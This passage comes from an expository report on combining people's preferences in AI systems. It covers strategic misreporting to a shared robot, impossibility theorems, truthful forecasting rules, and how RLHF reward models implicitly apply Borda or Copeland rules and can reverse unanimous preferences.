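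Scientists usually deal with this problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and they argue that preferring simplicity favours the wrong explanations. A program for any row of the table needs only a description of Bob's behaviour and a line or two of extra code. A realistic account also has to identify which of his choices were mistakes and how large each mistake was. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Preferring simple explanations doesn't even rule out that Bob wants the opposite of what he seems to want, because reversing both the reward function and the planner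 adds very little to the program.

These results about simplicity are less certain than the one-line theorem, because they depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic explanations are complex. But not all of this is needed for their practical conclusion that a robot can't learn what people want without *normative assumptions* about what counts as a mistake. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's wants and errors.

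Machine learning researchers usually assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones and make their errors at random. This assumption fails when errors are systematic. If Bob goes indoors every day because he always forgets the table in the garden, a robot that makes this assumption will conclude that he likes being indoors. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a promising attempt to fix this, which starts with a nearly rational planner and adapts it to fit someone who makes systematic errors.

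When a robot has several owners, the designer's choice of assumptions can also favour one of them. Alice may say that Bob avoids the garden because he overestimates his chance of being stung, while Bob says he just hates wasps. If the designer assumes that Bob is overestimating the risk, the robot will move lunch outside, as Alice wants.

### Lying about the cake

The robot could ask Alice and Bob for their beliefs. Suppose they have equal starting weights, and Bob truthfully says he is 90% sure the cake is green. Alice is 90% sure it is red, but tells the robot she thinks both colours are equally likely.

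If the cake is red, the odds move in her favour by 0.5 to 0.1, which gives her 83% of the weight. Telling the truth would have given her 90%, but 83% is still more than two thirds, so she gets the whole cake. If the cake is green, the odds are 0.5 to 0.9, which gives her 36% of the weight instead of 10%. That is just over a third, so she gets half the cake. By her true beliefs she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, compared with 27 if she tells the truth. Any report between 20% and 55% works equally well, so she doesn't have to judge the lie precisely.

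| Alice's report | Bob's report | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| truth | truth | all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 50% | truth | all to Alice | half each | 29 | 18 |
| truth | 50% | half each | all to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 50% | 50% | half each | half each | 20 | 20 |

If these are the only reports available, each of them does better by lying, whatever the other does. But when both lie, each expects 20 instead of the 27 they would expect if both were honest. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave everybody worse off. The result is no longer Pareto optimal by their true beliefs. However, their lies raise the total from 30 to 40 by any shared forecast, because lying cancels the bet.

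Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs, but either of them could still lie to the robot. Bob may know that Alice is sure of red and have no way to prove it to the robot.

Exaggerating utilities has the same effect. If Alice multiplies all her numbers by five, she again gets half of a green cake as well as all of a red one. Rescaling everyone's utilities prevents this, but it gives her a reason to hide her strongest dislikes. If she doesn't mention how much she would hate cake on her laptop, she keeps her influence, but the robot has no reason to avoid carrying the cake over the laptop.

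Critch points out that people may also overstate what they would get without a deal. Suppose Alice and Bob would each get 20 without a deal, and the robot uses Nash's bargaining rule. If both are honest, each expects 27. If Alice claims she would get 28 without a deal, the rule selects a lottery worth about 28.3 to her and 21 to Bob. If she claims 29, or if Bob claims 28 as well, no plan satisfies both claims, and each gets 20. Critch adds that people may misreport their beliefs to make the robot's decisions seem more important to them. Alice could say that eating in the dusty dining room will probably give her an asthma attack.

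### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved that, in general, no way of combining people's answers can make honesty always the best policy. Their theorem covers any rule that picks one outcome without using chance, where at least three outcomes are possible and people may have any preferences. Every such rule either lets one person dictate the outcome or is *manipulable*, meaning that in some situation somebody gets a better result by misreporting.

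For example, suppose Alice, Bob and Carol vote on where to eat. Alice votes for the garden, Bob for the dining room and Carol for the cellar, and the robot breaks the tie at random. If Alice values these places at 10, 6 and 0, her expected value is 16/3, or about 5.3. If she votes for the dining room instead, it wins and she gets 6.

This robot breaks ties by chance, so the version of the theorem that Gibbard published in 1978 applies to it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) applies both versions to robots that learn from several people. Under the 1978 version, the only rules using chance that never reward lying are mixtures of two kinds. One kind allows only two possible outcomes, and the other lets a single person choose from a fixed menu of lotteries. For instance, a robot could pick Alice or Bob at random and give that person whatever they want.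 Neither would have a reason to lie, but each could expect only 15 from the cake, compared with 20 from cutting it in half.

The theorem shows that manipulation is sometimes possible, but not how common or easy it is. It also doesn't apply if people's preferences are known to follow certain patterns. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol want the house at 18, 20 and 23 degrees, and each likes a temperature less the further it is from their ideal. If the robot averages their answers, Carol can say 31 and get 23. If it uses the median, it chooses 20, and she can't bring that closer to 23 by exaggerating. But in most choices that people share with a robot, the options don't lie along a single line like this.

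Charging people can also discourage them from exaggerating their preferences. Suppose lunch in the garden is worth $8 more to Alice than lunch indoors, while eating indoors is worth $5 more to Bob and $1 more to Carol. The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism*, or VCG, chooses the garden and charges Alice $6, which is what her answer cost the others. If Bob claimed $8 instead of $5, lunch would move indoors, but he would have to pay $7 for something worth $5 to him. However, a rich person can outbid a poor person who cares more.

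### Forecasters who want influence

The theorem is about preferences, but forecasters may lie too. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters who care about their score do best by reporting what they believe. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies forecasters who care instead about the weight an algorithm gives them. Pollsters, for instance, may lose business if a website gives them a low rating.

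Suppose an algorithm multiplies each forecaster's weight by 1 − rate × loss. Honest forecasts earn the highest expected weight if loss is the Brier score, but not if it is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. With the absolute difference, a forecaster who thinks rain is 49% likely can maximize their expected weight by saying 0%. Bayesian updating can also favor exaggerated forecasts, because it multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to what happened. Someone who thinks rain is 60% likely can expect their weight to be multiplied by 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 if they say so, but by 0.6 if they say 100%.

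Roughgarden and Schrijvers designed algorithms for absolute loss that give forecasters no incentive to lie, but the guarantees are weak. Their best randomized algorithm limits the long-run expected loss to 2.62 times that of the best forecaster. When forecasters are honest anyway, the standard method achieves a ratio of 1.

*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) argues that forecasters care about their share of the total weight, since doubling everybody's weight gives nobody more influence. Even the Brier score can then reward lying. Suppose Alice thinks rain is 50% likely and everybody else says it is impossible. If it rains, the others lose a lot of weight, so each bit of weight that Alice keeps gives her a larger share. She should therefore say slightly more than 50%.

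The solution is to avoid rescaling. Under Freeman and colleagues' rule, a person's new share is

share × (1 − rate × (own loss − average loss)),

where the average counts each person's loss in proportion to their share. Because some people gain exactly what others lose, the shares still add up to one. If Alice and Bob start with equal shares, give rain 20% and 60%, and it rains, a rate of 1/2 leaves her with 44% and him with 56%. For ten forecasters and 1,000 rounds, the rule limits regret to about 96, compared with about 34 for the best bound earlier in this report that covers any convex loss between 0 and 1. The cost may be smaller in practice. On data from an online forecasting contest, the rule's regret was almost identical to that of a standard algorithm that doesn't ensure honesty.

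This guarantee covers only people who look one round ahead. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) presents the first method that keeps forecasters honest even if they care about their influence in any later round, while its average regret falls towards zero. For each past event, the algorithm draws one forecaster at random and gives that person a penalty point with probability 1/2 + loss/4. It then follows whoever has the fewest points. A better forecast always reduces the chance of a point, so nobody gains by lying about one event to improve their position in another.

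With N forecasters and T rounds, the regret grows in proportion to √(T × N), apart from a logarithmic factor, so it is high for large groups. The proof that forecasters will report honestly requires each of them to treat events as independent. This excludes someone who is still learning how often it rains, because every wet day makes them expect more rain.

None of these methods would have stopped Alice from lying about the cake. She expects to get 82% of the weight if she tells the truth and only 79% if she lies, but she still lies because she wants cake rather than weight.

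### Living with your own demonstrations

A robot can also learn by watching people. In an *assistance game*, a robot helps a person whose goals it doesn't know. The robot does well when the person does, so the person has every reason to teach it honestly. When a robot helps several people, some of them may have a reason to mislead it.

Suppose the robot watches how Alice and Bob divide their time and copies the average. Alice wants it to spend 60% of its time on the garden, and Bob demonstrates 20%. If Alice demonstrates 60%, the robot will spend only 40% of its time there, but she can get the 60% she wants by spending all her time on the garden.

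*Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) shows that a computer can quickly find the best misleading demonstration for a common family of learning methods, so the difficulty of the calculation does not prevent manipulation. In the earlier paper, Fickinger and colleagues tested this on a small grid with three features that people might value. One simulated person did best with an honest demonstration when the other wanted something they both valued, but did better with a misleading one when the other cared only about the remaining feature.

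They compare this to what happened to Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Part of the problem was that the pranksters lost nothing by sending extreme messages.

People have less reason to fake their demonstrations if they have to live with the results. In the vote on lunch, suppose Alice must first eat one meal at the place she votes for, and this meal matters as much to her as the one the robot chooses. Voting honestly is now worth 10 + 5.3 = 15.3 to her, and voting for the dining room is worth 6 + 6 = 12. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that with three voters and three options, this change reduces the share of possible preferences for which lying can be worthwhile from 1/3 to 1/9.

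Fickinger and colleagues also prove that people never benefit from lying if they care enough about their own demonstrations. Suppose Alice scores every option with a whole number from 0 to 10. If she demonstrates anything but her favourite, she loses at least one point, and the robot's later choice can't gain her more than ten. She will therefore be honest if the demonstration matters more than ten times as much to her as the robot's choice. Fickinger and colleagues call such arrangements *collegial*, because people do much of the work themselves. The guarantee holds when the robot contributes little, but disappears as people rely on it for more.

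Honest demonstrations may not reveal enough either. If Alice always eats in the garden and Bob always eats in the cellar, the robot will never learn from watching them that both would be almost as happy in the dining room.

### Annotators with an agenda

Developers face these problems when they train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers. According to *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024), developers generally average this feedback and ignore the possibility that people misreport their preferences. Like Carol with the thermostat, an annotator who wants the model to be slightly more cautious could always choose the most cautious answer.

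*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method *strategyproof* if no annotator can gain by answering as a person with different preferences would, whatever the others do. A weaker version allows gains from lying up to a small fixed limit. The aim is to maximise average welfare, assuming the annotators represent the wider population. If they don't, the model may serve the wrong people even if every answer is honest. In this setting, annotators choose in advance which preferences to fake, rather than deciding on each comparison as it comes up. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the result as a trade-off between honest feedback and a good final model. Choosing Alice or Bob at random to decide about the cake involves a similar trade-off.

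Other researchers adjust each annotator's weight over time. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) treats training as a repeated game between a platform and its workers. It calls a method truthful if honesty earns workers more influence or pay over the whole job, and efficient if the platform's average regret falls to zero. Weights that reward agreement with the majority would be risky here, because they would penalise honest answers from the people who hate wasps.

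Developers can also pay for honest answers when nobody knows the right answer. In *Bayesian truth serum*, a method the survey mentions, people give their own answer and predict what others will say. They earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted.

A more recent approach is to train a neural network to make decisions and penalise it whenever somebody could gain by lying. During training, a search program looks for profitable lies. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that this can create false confidence, because a weak search will miss some of them. The finished system may then pass its tests but still reward someone who tries harder to find a profitable lie.

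How much this matters depends on who is giving the feedback. Someone paid by the hour to compare answers has little to gain from shifting a model's behaviour slightly, but a company or government that shares control of a powerful system may have a lot to gain.

### Evidence that one person keeps secret

A person can also mislead the robot by saying nothing. Suppose Bob looks inside the box and sees that the cake is green. If he tells Alice, they agree on the colour, the robot cuts the cake in half, and each of them gets 20. If he keeps quiet, he wins the bet and gets 30, while she gets nothing.

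His plan works only if she doesn't know that he has looked, so it breaks the theorem's assumption of common knowledge. She thinks he is 90% sure because of a hunch, but he is certain because of evidence that would convince her too.

Keeping information secret can be even more valuable over time. If Alice had persuaded Bob to adopt her better rain forecasts on the first day, her odds against him would never have grown to 2,650 to 1.

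Critch suggested trading weight for information, but such a trade is hard to arrange. Suppose the robot will plant vegetables for Alice in one of two beds, and only one gets enough sun. She values a good crop at 10 and has no idea which bed is better, so she expects 5. Bob knows which bed is better and doesn't care about vegetables. She could offer him more say over dinner in exchange for telling her, as long as she loses less than 5 by doing so. But she can't check what his information is worth until she has heard it, and by then she has no need to give him anything for it.

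Critch also proposes that people state how their beliefs would depend on each other's, and that the robot look for a stable pair of beliefs, which neither person would then change. Suppose Alice would settle halfway between her original 20% chance of rain and whatever Bob ends up believing, and Bob would settle halfway between his original 60% and whatever Alice ends up believing. The only stable pair is 33% for Alice and 47% for Bob. In other cases there may be more than one stable pair. If each would adopt the other's forecast, any shared number is stable. Alice and Bob could also lie about how far they would defer to each other.

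Critch and Russell recommend that later research model bargaining between two sides who can partly detect each other's intentions, because people and institutions have some ability to do this. A shared robot could help, for example by telling both owners whenever one of them opens the cake box.

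## What training on human comparisons does when people disagree

Alice and Bob's robot has two owners who can talk to each other, but a chatbot may have millions of users. Its developer usually learns what they want from annotators who compare pairs of answers, and RLHF trains the model on these comparisons. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) call RLHF the standard approach to aligning AI systems, but write that it largely sidesteps how to reconcile people's conflicting preferences.

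### From comparisons to a trained model

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), describes the usual procedure, which has three steps:

1. The developer takes a base model that can already answer questions and collects several of its answers to each prompt. Annotators see two answers at a time and pick the better one.
2. The developer fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score, to the annotators' choices.
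3. The developer trains the base model to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The second step needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Developers mostly use the *Bradley–Terry model*, under which the probability that an annotator prefers answer y to answer z is

P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))),

where r is the score, or reward. Two answers with equal rewards each win half of the time. An answer with a lead of 1 wins 73% of the time, and one with a lead of 3 wins 95% of the time. For each comparison, the loss is

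ln(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))).

This is the log loss used to score Alice's and Bob's weather forecasts, applied to the reward model's forecast of which answer the annotator would pick. The developer adjusts the reward model to minimize the total loss.

In the third step, the developer looks for the model that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the base model.

A larger β lets the model move further from its old probabilities. If training finds the exact optimum, each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(β × reward), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

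### One truth with noise, or several opinions

The Bradley–Terry formula has a single reward function and no term that identifies the annotator. If two people choose differently, the model treats the difference as noise around a reward they share. This is reasonable when people want the same thing and sometimes make mistakes. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, note that with one annotator whose choices follow the formula, the fitted rewards converge to that person's true rewards as the number of comparisons grows.

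With several annotators, the developer can no longer tell from a label why somebody chose an answer. One annotator may prefer an answer about cold remedies because she believes a false claim in it, and another may prefer it because it is short. Both produce the same label, so the developer can't correct the first person's mistake while respecting the second person's taste. Methods that estimate each annotator's reliability don't solve this, because they also count unusual tastes as errors.

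RLHF also weights people, though nobody has to choose the weights. Every comparison adds one term to the loss, so an annotator who labels a thousand pairs has ten times as many terms as one who labels a hundred. The number of terms doesn't depend on how accurate an annotator's beliefs are or how strongly they feel.

Comparisons also don't show how strongly people prefer an answer. Suppose one of two annotators rates y above z by 10 points and the other rates z above y by 1. If the developer picks one of them at random each time, y wins about 63% of the comparisons and leads by 4.5 points on average. If both annotators rate y higher by 0.55 points, y again wins about 63%. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can always recover people's average rewards from such data, even with two annotators, two answers and unlimited comparisons.

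### The election inside the reward model

If the reward model doesn't recover an average, it must combine people's opinions in some other way. To see how, suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to leave her job and write a novel. Answer A encourages her, answer B sets out the pros and cons, and answer C advises against it. Sixty percent of the annotators rank A first, B second and C third. The other 40% rank B first, C second and A third.

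| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (encourages) | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B (pros and cons) | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C (advises against) | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A beats both of the other answers in a majority vote, but B has the highest average win rate. Ranking options by average win rate is called the *Borda rule*. A Bradley–Terry reward model also ranks answers this way if it has unlimited data and can assign any score to each answer.

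The proof takes only a few lines. When the loss is as small as possible, a tiny change in the reward of any answer y can't reduce it, so the derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) is zero. If all pairs appear equally often, that derivative is proportional to

the sum over all other answers z of [predicted P(y over z) − actual P(y over z)].

For every answer, the average win rate that the model predicts must therefore equal the actual one. We can count an answer's comparison with itself as half a win in both averages, which doesn't change how the answers rank. The predicted average for y is then the average of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))) over all answers z. This is the same increasing function of r(y) for every y, so one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher average win rate. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo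 in 1929.

In the example, the fitted rewards are 0 for A, about 0.31 for B and about −1.24 for C. These rewards match all three average win rates but get the individual contests wrong. The model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%.

Training can then magnify a small lead. If the base model gives the three answers equally often and β is 1, the trained model gives B 51% of the time and A 38%. If β is 10, it gives B about 95% of the time and A less than 5%, although most annotators prefer A to B. Halpern and colleagues call the extreme form of this *preference collapse*, in which a model's answers concentrate on a few that score highly.

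Without C, A gets the higher reward instead, because it beats B by 60 to 40. Nobody ranks C first, and nobody has changed their mind about A and B, yet including C changes which of them the chatbot gives. This happens because the Borda rule counts how often an answer beats whatever else the developer happened to include. B beats C every time, while A beats C only 60% of the time, so comparisons with C help B more than A. If the developer draws the answers for each comparison at random, B gets the higher reward only when C makes up more than a fifth of the draws.

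### When the compromise is the better answer

The Borda rule's choice of B may still be the right one. Nobody ranks B last, whereas 40% of annotators rank A last. Suppose the larger group values A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0, and the smaller group values B at 10, C at 5 and A at 0. The average value is then 6 for A and 9.4 for B. Choosing B instead of A lowers the value for each person in the larger group by only 1 and raises it for each person in the smaller group by 10.

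The same rankings could also come from people who feel very differently. If the larger group values A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, and the smaller group values B at 10, C at 9 and A at 8, the average is 9.2 for A and 4.6 for B, so the majority is right to insist on A. If annotators always pick the answer they prefer, the comparisons are identical in both cases, and the developer cannot tell from the labels which case applies.

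Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority. Critics reply that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Blandness may be worth accepting when someone asks about quitting a job, but it is less obvious that a chatbot asked for a poem should write the one that the fewest people object to.

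### What no rule can do

One might look for a rule that respects majorities, ignores irrelevant options and never gets stuck. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that this is impossible in general. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) restates his conditions for AI developers. The rule must:

- accept any combination of individual rankings
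- produce a complete and *transitive* ranking, so that if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C
- rank A above B whenever everybody prefers A to B
- rank A against B using only people's preferences between those two (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*)

With at least three options, the only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships.

Arrow's theorem explains why C could change the result. An unrestricted reward model can be trained on any set of opinions. Its rewards are numbers, so they always produce a complete and transitive ranking. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the model ranks it higher because its average win rate is higher. No single annotator dictates the result, so the model must violate the remaining condition, independence.

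Deciding each pair by majority vote satisfies independence but can violate transitivity. Suppose the annotators fall into three equal groups. The first ranks the answers A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two thirds of the annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a *Condorcet cycle*, even though each annotator's ranking is consistent.

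In this cycle, each answer has an average win rate of one half, so a Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same reward. After the third step of RLHF, the chatbot therefore gives each answer as often as the base model did. The annotators disagree strongly, but the result is the same as if they had no preference among the answers.

Not every kind of disagreement produces cycles. With an odd number of people, preferences like those of Alice, Bob and Carol about the temperature of the house never produce a majority cycle. Encouragement, pros and cons, and discouragement also lie along a line, like temperatures, and the cycle appeared only when the group that disliked the middle answer was added.

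Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only people's rankings of the options. Harsanyi's weighted sum also uses how strongly people feel, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But to use the weighted sum, developers would have to collect more from people than choices between two answers.

### Majority labels change the rule

Before fitting the reward model, developers often keep only the majority's choice among the annotators who judged each pair. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent systems do this, and that it turns the Borda rule into *Copeland's rule*, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. In the example about the novel, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none. The chatbot now learns to encourage the user, and would do so even without C.

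So a step that looks like routine data cleaning can reverse the result. It also discards the size of each majority, so a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous vote. If the same 49% are outvoted on every comparison, their preferences have no effect on the reward model.

The size of the panel also matters. Suppose the developer draws three annotators at random for each pair and repeats this many times. By the jury theorem's arithmetic, A wins 64.8% of the three-person votes against B. The average win rates are then 0.648 for A and 0.676 for B, so B still has the higher reward. With panels of five, A wins 68.3% of the votes against B, and the average win rates are 0.683 for A and 0.659 for B, so A has the higher reward. Hiring two more annotators per pair would therefore change the chatbot's advice, even though the population's opinions stay the same.

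### How paraphrases move the result

The set of answers also matters because chatbots repeat themselves. If a developer samples six answers to the question about the novel, several may make the same points in different words. Suppose the six are A, B, C and three paraphrases of B, and annotators split evenly whenever they compare two versions of B.

A still beats every other answer 60% of the time, so its average win rate stays at 0.6. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A, all of those with C, and half of those with each of its three paraphrases. Its average falls from 0.7 to 0.58 because most of its comparisons are now with its paraphrases, and a smaller share are with C. A now has the higher reward.

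This sensitivity to near-duplicates is a well-known weakness of the Borda rule, and Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard RLHF method shares it. They call a method *robust to approximate clones* if adding an answer very similar to an existing one gives the two nearly equal rewards and hardly changes any other reward. Removing exact copies doesn't make a method robust in this sense, since a paraphrase may not share a sentence with the original. The weakness also lets anyone who can add answers to the data influence the result without changing any annotator's choices.

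Majority labels don't remove the problem. In the three-way cycle, every answer wins one contest. Suppose the developer adds a paraphrase of B and counts a tie as half a win. A then wins two contests, each version of B wins one and a half, and C still wins one, so A is the sole winner because B appeared twice.

Procaccia and colleagues address this by giving more weight to unusual answers. Language models produce coordinates, called *embeddings*, that place similar answers close together in a space. An answer's weight is the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. The method multiplies the loss for each comparison by the weights of both answers, so a group of paraphrases together gets roughly the weight that one of them would have had alone.

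In the example, suppose A, C and the group of B answers each occupy a third of the space. Each version of B then has a weight of 1/12. If we count an answer's comparison with itself as a tie, A's weighted average win rate is 0.57 and B's is 0.63, the same as before the developer added the paraphrases.

The guarantee requires people to have similar opinions of similar answers. In a case study, Procaccia and colleagues had language models annotate answers to a single prompt, then trained neural networks on the data with and without added clones. The clones affected the standard method significantly more than the weighted one. This supports the theory, but the test was small, with only one prompt and no human annotators.

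The weights also depend on the developer's choice of embedding, which can change the winner. If the region around C took up less than a fifth of the space, A would win instead of B. The embedding's measure of similarity can be as arbitrary as the sample of answers that the standard method depends on, but it stays the same when somebody adds a paraphrase.

### When everyone's preference loses

So far the reward model could give each answer any score. A real reward model has to score answers that were not in its training data, so it calculates rewards from an answer's features, and changing the score of one answer changes the scores of others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. They prove that such a model can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers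 the first.

An example adapted from theirs uses two features, detail and warmth. Two thirds of the annotators value both equally. The other third want less detail and don't care about warmth.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to two thirds (detail + warmth) | Value to one third (−detail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 1.0015 | 2.0005 | −0.999 |

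The two groups agree only on the last pair, where everybody slightly prefers answer 4 to answer 3. But a linear reward model that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on all six pairs gives detail a weight of about 0.35 and warmth about 0.17. Answer 4 loses 0.00035 for having less detail and gains only about 0.00026 for being warmer, so the model scores it below answer 3.

This happens because the model has only two weights to fit six comparisons. The large differences between answers 1, 2 and 3 strongly affect the loss, so they mostly determine the weights. Answers 3 and 4 are so similar that the loss for that pair is almost exactly ln 2 whichever one the model ranks higher. Minimizing the total loss therefore produces a model that ranks these two against the unanimous preference and fits the other comparisons slightly better.

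Comparing the model with Harsanyi's theorem also shows the mistake. One group values warmth and detail equally and the other dislikes detail, so any weighted sum of their utilities gives warmth at least as much weight as detail. The fitted reward gives warmth only about half as much weight as detail, so no weighting of the two groups could produce it.

The reversal in this example is tiny and would disappear if answers 3 and 4 differed by ten times as much. But it could be larger if the data contained many more comparisons among the first three answers, because the unanimous pair would then have even less influence on the fit.

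Ge and colleagues prove that the problem affects not just the Bradley–Terry loss but a broad family of convex losses, including the ones developers ordinarily use. Using majority labels doesn't solve it, because they also prove that any rule with a linear reward that uses only majority preferences must sometimes contradict a preference that everyone shares.

### Whether a bigger model or better data would help

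Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that using a more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem as long as the model's flexibility has a limit. For polynomials of any fixed degree, they construct a set of answers and three annotators for which the best-fitting reward reverses a unanimous preference. They prove the same for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the network's parameters have to stay within suitable bounds. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

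In these constructions, it takes more answers to make a more flexible model fail, with 8 needed for a polynomial of degree 2 and 112 for one of degree 10. The proofs also rely on deliberately placed answers, so they show that a failure can happen but not how often it does.

Hollender and Kraiczy also apply the result to systems in which the "voters" are written principles instead of people. Some developers have a model compare answers by principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and train a reward model on those judgments. If the same failure occurs, an answer that is less helpful and more toxic than another can get the higher reward. Overriding a unanimous preference is a more realistic concern with three principles than with thousands of annotators, who will rarely all agree.

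One explanation for the failure is that disagreement limits how large the reward model's feature weights can grow. When annotators disagree about a pair of answers, a large gap between the two rewards increases the training loss, because some annotators chose the answer with the lower reward. Common comparisons, and comparisons between very different answers, then have the most influence on how the limited weight is divided among features.

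This suggests changing the data instead of the model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, if at least two voters differ, a linear reward model always respects unanimity when the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly and all involve equally large differences. Developers can equalise the differences by rescaling them before calculating the loss. Covering every direction evenly is harder and may require new comparisons. Even then, the reward model can go against majorities, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that following every majority is desirable. If 51% want one thing and 49% want another, a compromise may be better than giving the 51% everything.

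### How often it happens with real preferences

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured these reversals on rankings by real people. The data come from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that writes statements to help groups find common ground. For each of 2,710 questions, five people had ranked four of the system's statements. The researchers repeatedly drew 500 questions, described each statement by 768 features from a language model, and fitted linear reward models. They fitted one with the Bradley–Terry loss and another with their own method, which penalises the model for each unanimous or majority preference it gets wrong.

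| Share of preferences that the reward model reversed | Bradley–Terry | Nasipuri and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| majority but not unanimous | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| both kinds together | 17.51% | 1.39% |

The Bradley–Terry model reversed about one unanimous preference in 45. The features can't be the main reason, because the other model used the same features and got nearly everything right. Most of the reversals must come from the loss or from how well the fitting procedure minimised it.

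Reversing a majority preference is easier to defend than reversing a unanimous one. Many of the majorities were presumably three people against two, and a model that ranks the minority's choice higher may produce a sensible compromise, as the Borda rule did with the pros and cons. Even a unanimous preference among five people can arise by chance when the wider population is divided. If 70% of people prefer one statement to another, five randomly chosen people will all prefer it about 17% of the time.

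Nasipuri and colleagues also counted the reversals on the same preferences they had used to fit the models. With 768 adjustable weights and 2,000 statements, a method designed to avoid reversals has a lot of flexibility to avoid them on those preferences. A chatbot developer would care more about preferences between answers the reward model has never seen, where the method's advantage could be much smaller.

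## Other rules for combining preferences and what they guarantee

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much people lose, which a count of the preferences a reward model reverses doesn't show. They divide the average utility people could get from the best possible model by the average they get from the model that a training method produces. The method's *distortion* is the largest value this ratio can reach, whatever people want. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

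For example, most annotators wanted the chatbot to encourage the aspiring novelist. In one version of the story, encouragement had an average value of 6, while giving the pros and cons averaged 9.4. A method that always follows the majority would choose encouragement, so its distortion is at least 9.4/6, or about 1.57.

### Why mistakes carry information

In that story, annotators always picked the answer they preferred, so their labels didn't show how much they cared. Gölz and colleagues assume that people make mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake. Each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses between two answers according to their own Bradley–Terry formula, which multiplies the gap between the answers' utilities by a number η.

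The number η measures how sharply people distinguish between answers. If η is 4.6, someone choosing between the best and worst possible answers picks the worst 1% of the time. Someone who barely prefers one answer to another picks almost at random.

This randomness helps the developer. In one version of the novelist's story, the larger group barely preferred encouragement to the pros and cons, and in the other it strongly preferred encouragement. If we divide those utilities by ten and let people make mistakes with η at 4.6, encouragement wins 37% of its comparisons with the pros and cons in the first version and 70% in the second, so a majority vote now picks the better answer in both.

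The improvement depends on everyone's mistakes following the same curve. If the larger group were more careless, its labels would look like weak preferences, and the developer would give its wishes too little weight.

### The best that one comparison per person can do

Even when people's mistakes are helpful, some populations' preferences are impossible to work out. Suppose a chatbot can suggest any of a hundred dinner recipes, and only recipe A is gluten-free. About 19% of users can't eat gluten, so they value A at 1 and every other recipe at 0. The remaining users value A at 0 and every other recipe at 0.1.

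With η at 4.6, people who avoid gluten pick A 99% of the time, and everyone else picks it 39% of the time. Overall, A wins half of its comparisons, and so do the other recipes when compared with each other, because nobody prefers any of them to another. If each person compares only one pair, every pair looks like a tie, and the developer can find A only by luck. A is worth 0.19 on average and each of the other recipes is worth 0.08, so a developer who guesses gets, on average, less than half of the possible value.

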